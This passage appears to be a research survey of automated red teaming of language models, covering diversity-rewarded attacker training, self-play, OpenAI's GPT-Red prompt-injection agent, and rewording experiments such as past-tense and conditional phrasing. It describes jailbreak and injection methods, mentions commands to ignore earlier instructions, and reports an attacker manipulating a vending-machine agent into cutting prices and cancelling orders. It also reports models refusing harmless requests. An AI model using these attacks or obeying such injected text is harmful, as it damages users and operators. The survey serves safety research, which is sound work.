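A repeated prompt soon has its own copies as neighbours, and the bonus disappears.

The other weakness is that the attacker still tries to make every answer as harmful as possible. A classifier might score one answer 0.96 and another 0.83, but a tester wants to know about both. DiveR-CT treats success as a constraint and maximises variety among attackers that satisfy it:

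maximise average variety, subject to average harm ≥ d.

A second constraint limits gibberish. During training, each constraint's weight rises while the attacker violates that constraint and falls once the attacker complies. In the bookshop, with d at 0.5, the attacker can ask A, B and C equally often without penalty. Zhao and colleagues report that their method produced more varied prompts than the curiosity method at several levels of success. They also found that the curiosity method's fixed weights made its success fall sharply against Llama models with stronger safety training, while their adjustable weights kept success near the chosen level.

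### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build variety into the objective itself. They learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) ÷ Σ R(x′), summed over all possible outputs.

If the bookshop's attacker sampled prompts in proportion to their rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it would ask A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%. Sampling this way keeps known attacks in use, but finding new ones still takes exploration. Lee and colleagues adapted the method to red teaming in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*. According to Zhao and colleagues, that attacker started from 3,003 existing toxic prompts and was not rewarded for finding other kinds of attack.

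Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, trained small attackers in English and Turkish against Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. The attacker first learned to imitate hostile prompts, then trained as a GFlowNet, and finally imitated its own best attacks. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if a classifier's average score for five answers exceeded 0.5. In one comparison, the success rate was 8% with the first stage alone and 79% with all three, while the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, meaning the prompts also became more varied.

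The Turkish prompts were more alike than the English ones but succeeded more often against the 4B model. Against the 12B version, the English prompts remained highly successful and the Turkish ones did much worse. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the Turkish prompts. Another possible explanation is that the larger model understands Turkish better and recognises more of the harmful requests. They also argue that high toxicity makes up for the similarity between prompts, which is hard to accept when the purpose is to find different weaknesses.

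### Filling a grid of risks and styles

Two prompts can use different words and still rely on the same trick, so the tester has to define which differences matter. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a grid, or archive. Each row is a type of risk, such as fraud, and each column is a style of attack, such as role play or slang. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. A language model alters a stored prompt, and the new version replaces the prompt in its cell if it scores higher. A high-scoring role-play attack can't displace a lower-scoring one written in slang, because they belong to different cells. Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts without training the attacker, so a new target requires a new search.

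Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, turned the grid into a training signal. Their grid has 14 risks and 11 styles, or 154 cells. The software picks a risk c and a style s and tells the attacker to write a prompt that fits both. The reward is the average, over the target's answers y, of

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y),

where the terms are the judges' probabilities that the answer falls under the chosen risk and the prompt has the chosen style, and the harm score of the answer. Suppose the attacker's instructions call for a hypothetical scenario about fraud. A prompt that draws a very harmful answer about fraud, but hardly looks hypothetical, might earn 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.07. One that draws a milder answer in the right style might earn 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43. An attacker that always uses its favourite trick therefore earns little whenever the software asks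 for a different style.

The system trains four attackers, each with its own share of the styles, and regularly reassigns them so that each attacker gets the styles it produces most. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on three open models. The quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell, so its maximum is 154. Coverage is the share of cells that contain any prompt. REINFORCE is ordinary reinforcement learning with no reward for variety.

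| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: QD score, coverage | Gemma 2 9B: QD score, coverage | Qwen2.5 7B: QD score, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

A cell counts as full even if its prompt scores badly, so 96% coverage does not mean that 96% of the combinations broke the model. On Llama, the QD score divided by the number of full cells is about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for GFlowNets. The new method's gain therefore came from filling more cells, since its prompts were no stronger on average. Coverage also does not measure how much of the whole attack space the grid represents.

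The comparison also favours the method whose reward matches the benchmark. Wang and colleagues checked for part of this bias by having a different model relabel the styles. Their method still led, with a QD score on Llama of 96.2 against 71.7 for GFlowNets. They also tested a simpler version without reinforcement learning, which only named the desired cell in the attacker's instructions. It covered 75% to 83% of the grid, slightly more than GFlowNets on every target. Telling the attacker what kind of prompt to write seems to account for much of the improvement in coverage.

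A grid requires someone to choose the rows and columns in advance. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) generates the goals automatically instead. Each goal comes with an instruction for the attacker and criteria for judging whether the attack succeeded. One harmless example of a goal is to make an assistant persuade its user to exercise every day. The criteria become a reward specific to that goal, so an attack that produces advice about exercise earns nothing when the goal is something else. The attacker could still use the same trick for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues also reward it for attacks that differ from its past attempts.

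### Training against an opponent that learns

In self-play, the attacker and the defender train together. Once the defender learns to resist the prompt the attacker uses most, that prompt stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalise the attacker for prompts that resemble its earlier successes. They removed the self-play loop and the penalty, separately and together, to see what each contributed. Their variety score is close to zero when the prompts are nearly identical.

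| Attacker's training | Variety score | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Self-play only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither safeguard had the highest success rate on the weaker target but almost no variety, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have chosen the worst of the four attackers for finding different flaws. On the harder target, this attacker hardly ever succeeded. Its success rate there is 0.2% in the paper's table but 2.8% in the text, which matches the table's figure for the attacker trained with only the penalty. Self-play preserved more variety than the penalty did.

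Self-play does not always prevent collapse. Tava's attacker became less varied while its defender was learning, and so did the one in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which Tava tried to reproduce. In that study, keeping the attacker's word choices random did not change its dominant strategy. The researchers concluded that a reward for variety has to compare strategies rather than words, and they suggested training against a varied pool of defenders. Tan and colleagues had included several other models as targets besides the learning defender, and OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale.

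### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacking agent that OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model. They call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. Most of its tasks involve prompt injection, with some jailbreaks. The self-play loop for an injection works as follows:

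1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, typically the result of a tool the defender uses, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It sees how the defender responds, revises its text and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
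4. Automatic checks decide whether the submitted attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's original task.
7. The system updates both models and starts again.

In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could test drafts and learn from each reply. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

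The validity checks are meant to stop the attacker from winning by breaking the rules of the exercise. A criminal might control one web page that an assistant reads, but not the assistant's search tool. GPT-Red may therefore change only the designated text or file, sometimes within limits on length and format. If it replaces an image, the new image must still contain what the defender needs to finish its task. For jailbreaks, the checks reject prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Programs and language models carry out these checks. Wallace and colleagues judged them highly effective after inspecting examples, but give no error rate.

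In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker alone, without a defender that learned, also made collapse more likely, and the resulting attacks worked less well on other models. Adding many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, made relying on a single trick less rewarding, so the attacker did better by probing each model for its particular weaknesses.

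To check this, the team trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence of varied strategies. The result is good evidence that the attacker adapted to its opponents, but weaker evidence that it varied its attacks against any one of them, since an attacker with one narrow trick per defender would produce a similar result. For variety within a single task, they rely on their own reading of the attacks. They describe simple attacks early in training, such as fake system messages and commands to ignore earlier instructions, followed later by text that imitates the target's own reasoning.

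Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public injection competition held in late 2025. For each scenario, they replaced the human-written attack with one written by a model, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and did better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than the humans. The competition's goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the result is not just memorisation. But the organisers had already decided what to attack and where the hostile text would go, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

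Two other tests put GPT-Red in less familiar settings. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In the other test, GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

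### What GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, rewarding the model for resisting them. In a simulated version of the injection competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any of the earlier models tested. That figure is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher. But the safeguards around OpenAI's deployed models, which the simulation left out, would make a real attack harder.

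The team also withheld some attacks, datasets and the whole field of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets, depending on the set. For one collection, the model trained on the weaker half of the attacks and was tested on the stronger half. When the team replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One was initially recorded as a success, but a human check found that this was a grading error.

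The biggest improvement was on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in much besides training on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without them. In their smaller experiments, which provide better evidence of cause and effect, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on withheld tests than defenders trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts.

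The simulated competition is the most relevant of these results for estimating risk because GPT-Red could adapt to the finished model, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The replayed human attacks came from a different source but could not adapt. Neither test shows how well GPT-5.6 would resist a determined attacker using a kind of trick that GPT-Red never learned.

### Goals absent from training

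In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested more directly whether an attacker can pursue goals it was not trained on. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, with GRPO on some goals from garak and tested it on others, including kinds of harm that content-safety datasets usually neglect.

For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the answers. The attacker received the goal with an example and a suggested disguise. It got a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. Because the large model can write the examples, disguises and rubric from a plain description of the goal, a tester can give the trained attacker a new goal without building a new judge.

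| Goals | Untrained Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 33.9% | 85.0% | A language model with the rubric |
| Withheld from training | 20.9% | 29.4% | garak's detectors |

The gain on familiar goals was about 51 points, compared with 8.5 on withheld ones. Part of the difference may come from the change of judge, since the detectors check for specific signs of success and can miss others. On some withheld goals, both attackers scored zero because the large model's examples no longer matched what the detector checked for. There were also signs of overfitting, as success on some withheld goals peaked after one pass through the training data while success on familiar goals kept rising. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the withheld goals, so the choice of training target mattered here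 too.

GPT-Red seems to have kept more of its skill in new settings than Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker did, but the two results are not directly comparable. GPT-Red started from a far stronger model, used vastly more computing power and could revise an attack after seeing the defender's response. The other attacker wrote each prompt without that feedback, and the goals withheld from its training were types of harm, whereas GPT-Red faced new prompt injection scenarios.

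Successful prompts from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied prompts. The suggested examples and disguises probably helped, since the attacks often used them. In some runs, adding an explicit reward for variety improved both variety and success on withheld goals, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

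## Experiments that change only the wording

GPT-Red and similar attackers can change the trick, the length and the details of a prompt at once, so a success doesn't show which change mattered. A paired experiment isolates the wording. The researcher writes two versions of one request that differ in a single feature, sends both to the same model and compares the refusal rates.

### Keeping the request the same

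Changing "Name the killer" to "Who was the killer?" is a rewording, because the bookshop's customer wants the same secret and gives no new reason for wanting it. Adding "I'm writing a quiz for my book club" is a reframing, because it adds context without changing the request. "Is it rude to tell a friend who the killer was?" is a different request, because the chatbot can answer it without revealing the secret.

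These categories are easy to confuse, so researchers need to check that an edit did not change the request itself. For *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) took 200 requests for help with research misconduct and had Claude Fable 5.1 change one feature of each. Claude refused to edit 40 of them. GPT-5.5 then labelled the other 160 pairs against a list of features, and the researchers kept the 116 in which the intended feature had changed and the other features linked to refusal had not. They also confirmed that the tested models still recognised at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct. The 40 requests Claude refused to edit may well have been the most alarming, so the remaining sample is probably somewhat mild.

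Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both versions.

| Edit | Pairs | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| State the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| State what the user stands to gain | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Give better writing, not deception, as the goal | 13 | 44% | 41% |

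The 36-point rise in the top row, which Meguimtsop and Acuna emphasise, is weak evidence about the effect of wording because that edit replaces the request with a question about ethics. The other edits keep the task and change what the user reveals about it. Their effects range in size from 3 to 16 points, and the 3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

### Tense, grammar and language

The best-known rewording experiment changes the tense of a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one past-tense rewrite and 88% within 20 rewrites, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 88% fell to 65% with a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% within 20 rewrites. Future-tense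 rewrites were less effective, with 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

Besides changing the tense, the edit turned commands into questions, and a question about what people once did encourages a historical answer. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the method on OpenAI's o1 models, they found that many supposed successes contained only generic information.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of tense from that of other grammatical changes. They used a language model to produce eight grammatical forms of each of 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones, and checked samples by hand. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with one attempt per prompt. The bookshop examples are only illustrations.

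| Form | Illustration | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Name the killer. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | I want to know the killer's name. | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | How is the killer unmasked? | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | Who is the killer? | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | Who will the killer be? | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | Who was the killer? | 17 | 17 |
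| Noun phrase | The identity of the killer. | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | If one had to name the killer, who would it be? | 24 | 8 |

Requests phrased as past-tense questions drew 17 harmful answers. Turning the command into a present-tense question accounts for 11 of these, and the past tense adds only six. The conditional drew more harmful answers than either tense. The WildGuard classifier, which judged the answers, matched human labels on about 92% of a sample of 120. Nearly all of its errors were harmful answers it failed to flag, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

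Klerings and colleagues also tested 16 open models, some of them from 2025, with ten attempts per prompt. The conditional was the most effective form on every model. Compared with commands, it raised the share of requests answered at least once by 15 (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points. Larger models were not reliably safer. The team tested no closed models, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o's successors still have the problem.

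There is less evidence about other changes in surface form. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tried eleven styles and found fearful, curious and compassionate wording especially effective, though a frightened tone changes more than the wording because it also implies something about the speaker. Altered spelling mostly appears in attacks that try many random variants, so its effect is hard to separate from that of repeated attempts.

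Results conflict on whether translating a request gets it past guardrails. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites research in which ChatGPT gave unsafe output about 81% of the time in languages with little training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite other work in which refusal training carried over well from one language to another. A model may also misunderstand a request in a language it handles poorly, which makes both refusals and failures to refuse harder to interpret.

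### Insistence and ordinary-looking contexts

The most detailed experiment on framing involves MedGemma-4B, a small open model that Google tuned for medicine. Google's documentation prohibits the model from naming a drug dose, giving a definite diagnosis, prescribing treatment, saying whether two drugs are safe together, or telling someone to skip emergency care. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) tested each of these five behaviours with 50 questions, asking each question in six ways and repeating each version three times. This gave 4,500 trials, or 150 for each combination of behaviour and phrasing. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the prohibited behaviour.

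| Prohibited behaviour | Plain question | Question repeated three times | Order to ignore what it knows | Demand for an answer | Presented as an exam question | User cites a doctor's unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a drug combination | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 51% |
| Diagnosis | 33% | 49% | 52% | 48% | 84% | 59% |
| Dose | 17% | 36% | 18% | 19% | 71% | 36% |
| Treatment | 5% | 12% | 3% | 4% | 18% | 47% |
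| Skipping emergency care | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| All five | 29% | 37% | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |

Orders and demands raised the overall success rate by only three or four points, while the exam setting raised it by 24 points. When Buskila took the majority result of the three repetitions, the exam setting turned 69 of the 250 questions from failures into successes and only two from successes into failures. A filter that looks for phrases like "ignore your instructions" would therefore catch some of the least effective prompts but miss the much more effective exam setting.

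There were exceptions to the averages. For example, orders and demands raised the rate for diagnosis by 15 to 19 points. Buskila's paired tests found no significant overall effect for either, but a regression on the same answers found small effects. Insistence therefore did little against this model on most topics, but the results don't show that it had no effect.

Citing a doctor's advice worked on the two topics that MedGemma otherwise guarded best, treatment and emergencies. But it also changes the request, because the user now asks whether the model agrees with a specific, dangerous claim. In the plain version, a correct warning that two drugs are unsafe together counts as a breach, since the model should leave that judgment to a clinician. When the user cites a doctor, the judge checks whether the model endorses the bad advice, so the same warning may not count. The fall from 87% to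 51% for drug combinations may therefore partly reflect this difference in scoring. This is another reason the rates measure breaches of Google's policy rather than harm to patients.

Buskila scored the answers with two other automatic judges, and all three agreed on only 36% of them. The overall rate for exam questions was 53%, 33% or 10%, depending on the judge. Buskila argues that the ranking of the manners is still reliable. This holds for the exam setting, which came first or second with every judge, but the doctor's advice ranged from first to last.

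Claiming authority can also backfire. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more often when the prompt invoked a lawyer's or a supreme court's authority. The researchers reworded these claims, keeping length and style the same, to check that the claims themselves caused the increase. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 prompts with one wording of the lawyer's claim and 12 with the other. Apertus refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase. Both wordings increased refusals, but for Apertus the paraphrase increased them substantially more.

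### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Stand-alone safety classifiers have to infer a prompt's purpose from its text alone, so wording might matter even more to them. Young tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which placed the request in a business or research setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

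About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a classifier that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This difference explains part of the fall in scores for permissive classifiers, but not for Qwen3Guard. Judging by Young's totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones.

But the new prompts are different requests, not rewordings of the public ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. One prompt presented as a hard-to-detect attack asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest security officer might ask. The fall could also have several causes, including that some classifiers had trained on the public prompts. The result is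 good evidence that a score on public prompts can badly overstate performance on new ones, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

Young's other experiment did hold the test prompts fixed, and gave five classifiers their instructions in seven formats. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard's robustness to the wording of its instructions did not protect it from unfamiliar attacks.

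*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes individual errors made by a much smaller classifier, also called GLiGuard. The classifier missed some harmful requests inside long stories or role play, and others that were phrased indirectly. It also wrongly labelled a question about charging for a newsletter as crime and one about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. The team picked these examples by hand and doesn't report how often each type of error occurred. They also found many questionable labels in the benchmarks, such as "unsafe" for a question about how to "wipe out the competition".

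### Harmless requests that models refuse

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for this kind of false alarm with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, for example because they use a violent word in an innocent sense. FalseReject, a successor from 2025, has a test set of 1,187 hand-labelled prompts in 46 categories. GLiGuard's scores show why such tests are useful. At judging models' answers, it scored highest of seven classifiers on HarmBench, with 91.0 out of 100, but only 74.3 on XSTest, where WildGuard scored 94.7.

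Models can also refuse a harmless question that contains no violent words. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports on paraphrased requests for recommendations. Models never refused requests for a list. For doctors and nursing homes, they refused between 64% and 84% of the time when the request asked for advice or asked whom to trust.

If a model's refusals depended only on what a request asks for, rewording the request would change neither kind of error. In the Gemma results, harmful requests got through least often when phrased as commands or statements, but those forms also produced the most false alarms. The conditional let the most harmful requests through and produced the fewest false alarms. The bookshop's filter would behave similarly if it added two points to every command. Rewording a command as a conditional would then lower its score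 whether the message was honest or dishonest, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

Phrasing a request as a command is not enough by itself to cause a refusal. When Klerings and colleagues gave three models 60 everyday requests as commands, the models refused at most 1% of the time. The command form seems to matter only when the topic is already suspicious.

Training data is a plausible cause. Klerings and colleagues examined three open training collections and found that commands made up between 59% and 87% of the prompts, depending on the collection and training stage. They then trained a Llama model on safety examples written only as commands. Within ten attempts, it answered 85% of harmful requests written in the conditional and none written as commands. When they instead used the same safety examples in varied forms, the rate fell to 8% for the conditional but rose to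 23% for commands.

Models can often identify a bad request that they go on to fulfil. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked their eight models whether the most covertly worded requests involved misconduct, and the models said that 91% did. When given the same requests as tasks, they refused only 33%. The 91% is partly inflated, because the models also said that about a quarter of the harmless requests involved misconduct. But telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals of all misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 2% to 6%. The models evidently had much of the information they needed to refuse, but the wording affected whether they acted on it.

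Other remedies make models refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt the same way with or without a jailbreak around it. Attack success on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model became substantially less willing to answer harmless prompts from XSTest.

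### Prompts near a model's boundary

An edit can flip a decision more easily if the model was already close to deciding the other way. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for such prompts deliberately. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, tests chat models and not stand-alone classifiers. It uses a formula from educational testing:

probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

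where θ is the model's ability and β the prompt's difficulty. Passing means refusing a harmful request or, on a separate scale, answering a harmless one. A model passes half the time when θ equals β, and 88% of the time when θ is 2 higher.

If a rewording raises β by 1, a model that passed 50% of the time will pass 27% of the time, while one that passed 98% of the time will still pass about 95%. The same edit can therefore look powerful on one model and useless on another. This may also be why the exam setting had such a large effect on diagnosis and dose in MedGemma but none on emergencies.

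To build the scales, Wang, Yu and Zhang combined requests with up to three complications, such as a role-play setting, and ran each prompt 40 times on each of nine open models. They kept about 300 prompts for each of the two scales. For a new model outside the range these cover, a search program tries further combinations and rewards itself by

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the observed pass rate. The reward is highest at 50%, whereas an ordinary attacker would push p towards zero.

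The team placed five new models on the scales. Falcon-H1R-7B had the highest ability to refuse harmful requests (3.60, against −0.76 to 1.05 for the nine original models) and the lowest ability to answer harmless ones (−2.20, against −1.27 to 0.81). A test of harmful requests alone would have ranked it as the safest model without revealing its weakness on harmless ones. The single scale is a simplification. For the prompts the search found, the formula's predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed rates by about 0.15 to 0.3, partly because different prompts are hard for different models.

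### How often one rewording is enough

The 57% success rate on GPT-4o in 2024 is the highest here for a single rewording of seriously harmful requests. On Gemma 2 2B, the seven alternatives to a command succeeded between 2% and 24% of the time. With ten attempts at each request, the conditional's advantage over commands on that model grew from 24 percentage points to 60. Headline figures based on the most successful form and ten attempts reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve, which is much more than one change of grammar usually does.

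Meguimtsop and Acuna provide the most relevant figures for closed models from 2026. The eight models they tested refused 85% of the most overt requests for help with research misconduct and 33% of the most covert, but the covert versions change several features at once. The choice of model mattered at least as much. Across all levels of openness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, while GPT-4o helped with 72.5% of those it had identified. Developers may train models less thoroughly to refuse research misconduct than to refuse help with weapons or malware, so these rates could overstate the risk for more dangerous requests. None of these experiments measures how often one plain rewording of a dangerous request works on a leading closed model from 2026.

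A rewording that gets past one model's guardrails may fail on another, even a closely related one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports experiments on small models, with up to a billion parameters, in which a jailbreak that broke one model could fail on another from a separate training run on the same data recipe. The paper suggests that each new run may need its own red teaming. If larger models behave the same way, a list of wordings that failed against last month's version of a model is poor evidence of how this month's version will respond to them.

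## Measurements inside the model that explain the effect of wording

Some explanations of the wording effect concern what the model learned in training, and others concern how it represents a prompt internally. Testing the second kind requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so most of the evidence comes from small open models released before 2026. The effect persists in newer models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results for Gemma-4-31B, which was given eight tries at each of 647 harmful requests. It answered 53% of them at least once when the phrasing was indirect and 2% when it was blunt.

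### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, the initial training on a vast collection of text. A model may therefore be able to follow requests in an unusual format without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that format.

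If objectives compete, an added instruction should work only when it makes refusing harder. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. With no added instruction, GPT-4 answered one request. It answered seven when told to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, but only two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered eight when given rules against using the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed.

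Mismatched generalisation predicts that new abilities bring new weaknesses. One test used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, and answered 11 of the 32 requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, mostly because it couldn't understand the prompts. But with the most popular role-play jailbreak, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 31 requests and GPT-4 answered 24. Claude v1.3 answered none of the role-play prompts, and even refused a harmless request presented that way, but it answered 12 of the requests in Base64. Anthropic had apparently trained it against role play, and that training did not carry over to encoded text.

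Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. A common training method penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained version, so some conflict with safety is built into training. Larger models also acquire abilities that safety training may not cover. They conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request written in Base64 unless it can decode it.

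Mismatched generalisation fits the grammar experiments well, since a model whose safety training used only commands still answered most harmful requests phrased as conditionals. The exam questions that worked on MedGemma are harder to classify. They may have made answering seem more important than caution, or safety training may have included few exam questions. Almost any successful jailbreak fits one cause or the other after the fact, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the strongest models were closed.

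Two papers from 2026 tested narrower versions of these ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination. This supports mismatched generalisation, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tested a form of competing objectives by altering models' activations to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, and increasing sycophancy hardly changed refusal. Pleasing the user and refusing therefore do not seem to be opposite ends of a single scale. But Wei and colleagues had in mind the objective of following instructions, which is different from sycophancy, so these results do not rule out their explanation.

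### Refusal as a direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, discuss has 1,536 dimensions and the largest has 5,120. To find what harmful prompts have in common, researchers record the activations for many harmful and many harmless prompts at the same layer and token position. They then average each group and subtract:

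r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts.

Features that vary in the same way within both groups tend to cancel out. The result, r, is the direction from typical harmless prompts towards typical harmful ones.

Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 and then intervened on the direction they found. According to *Minionese* (2026), removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. These interventions are strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, because a correlation alone could have meant that it was only a by-product.

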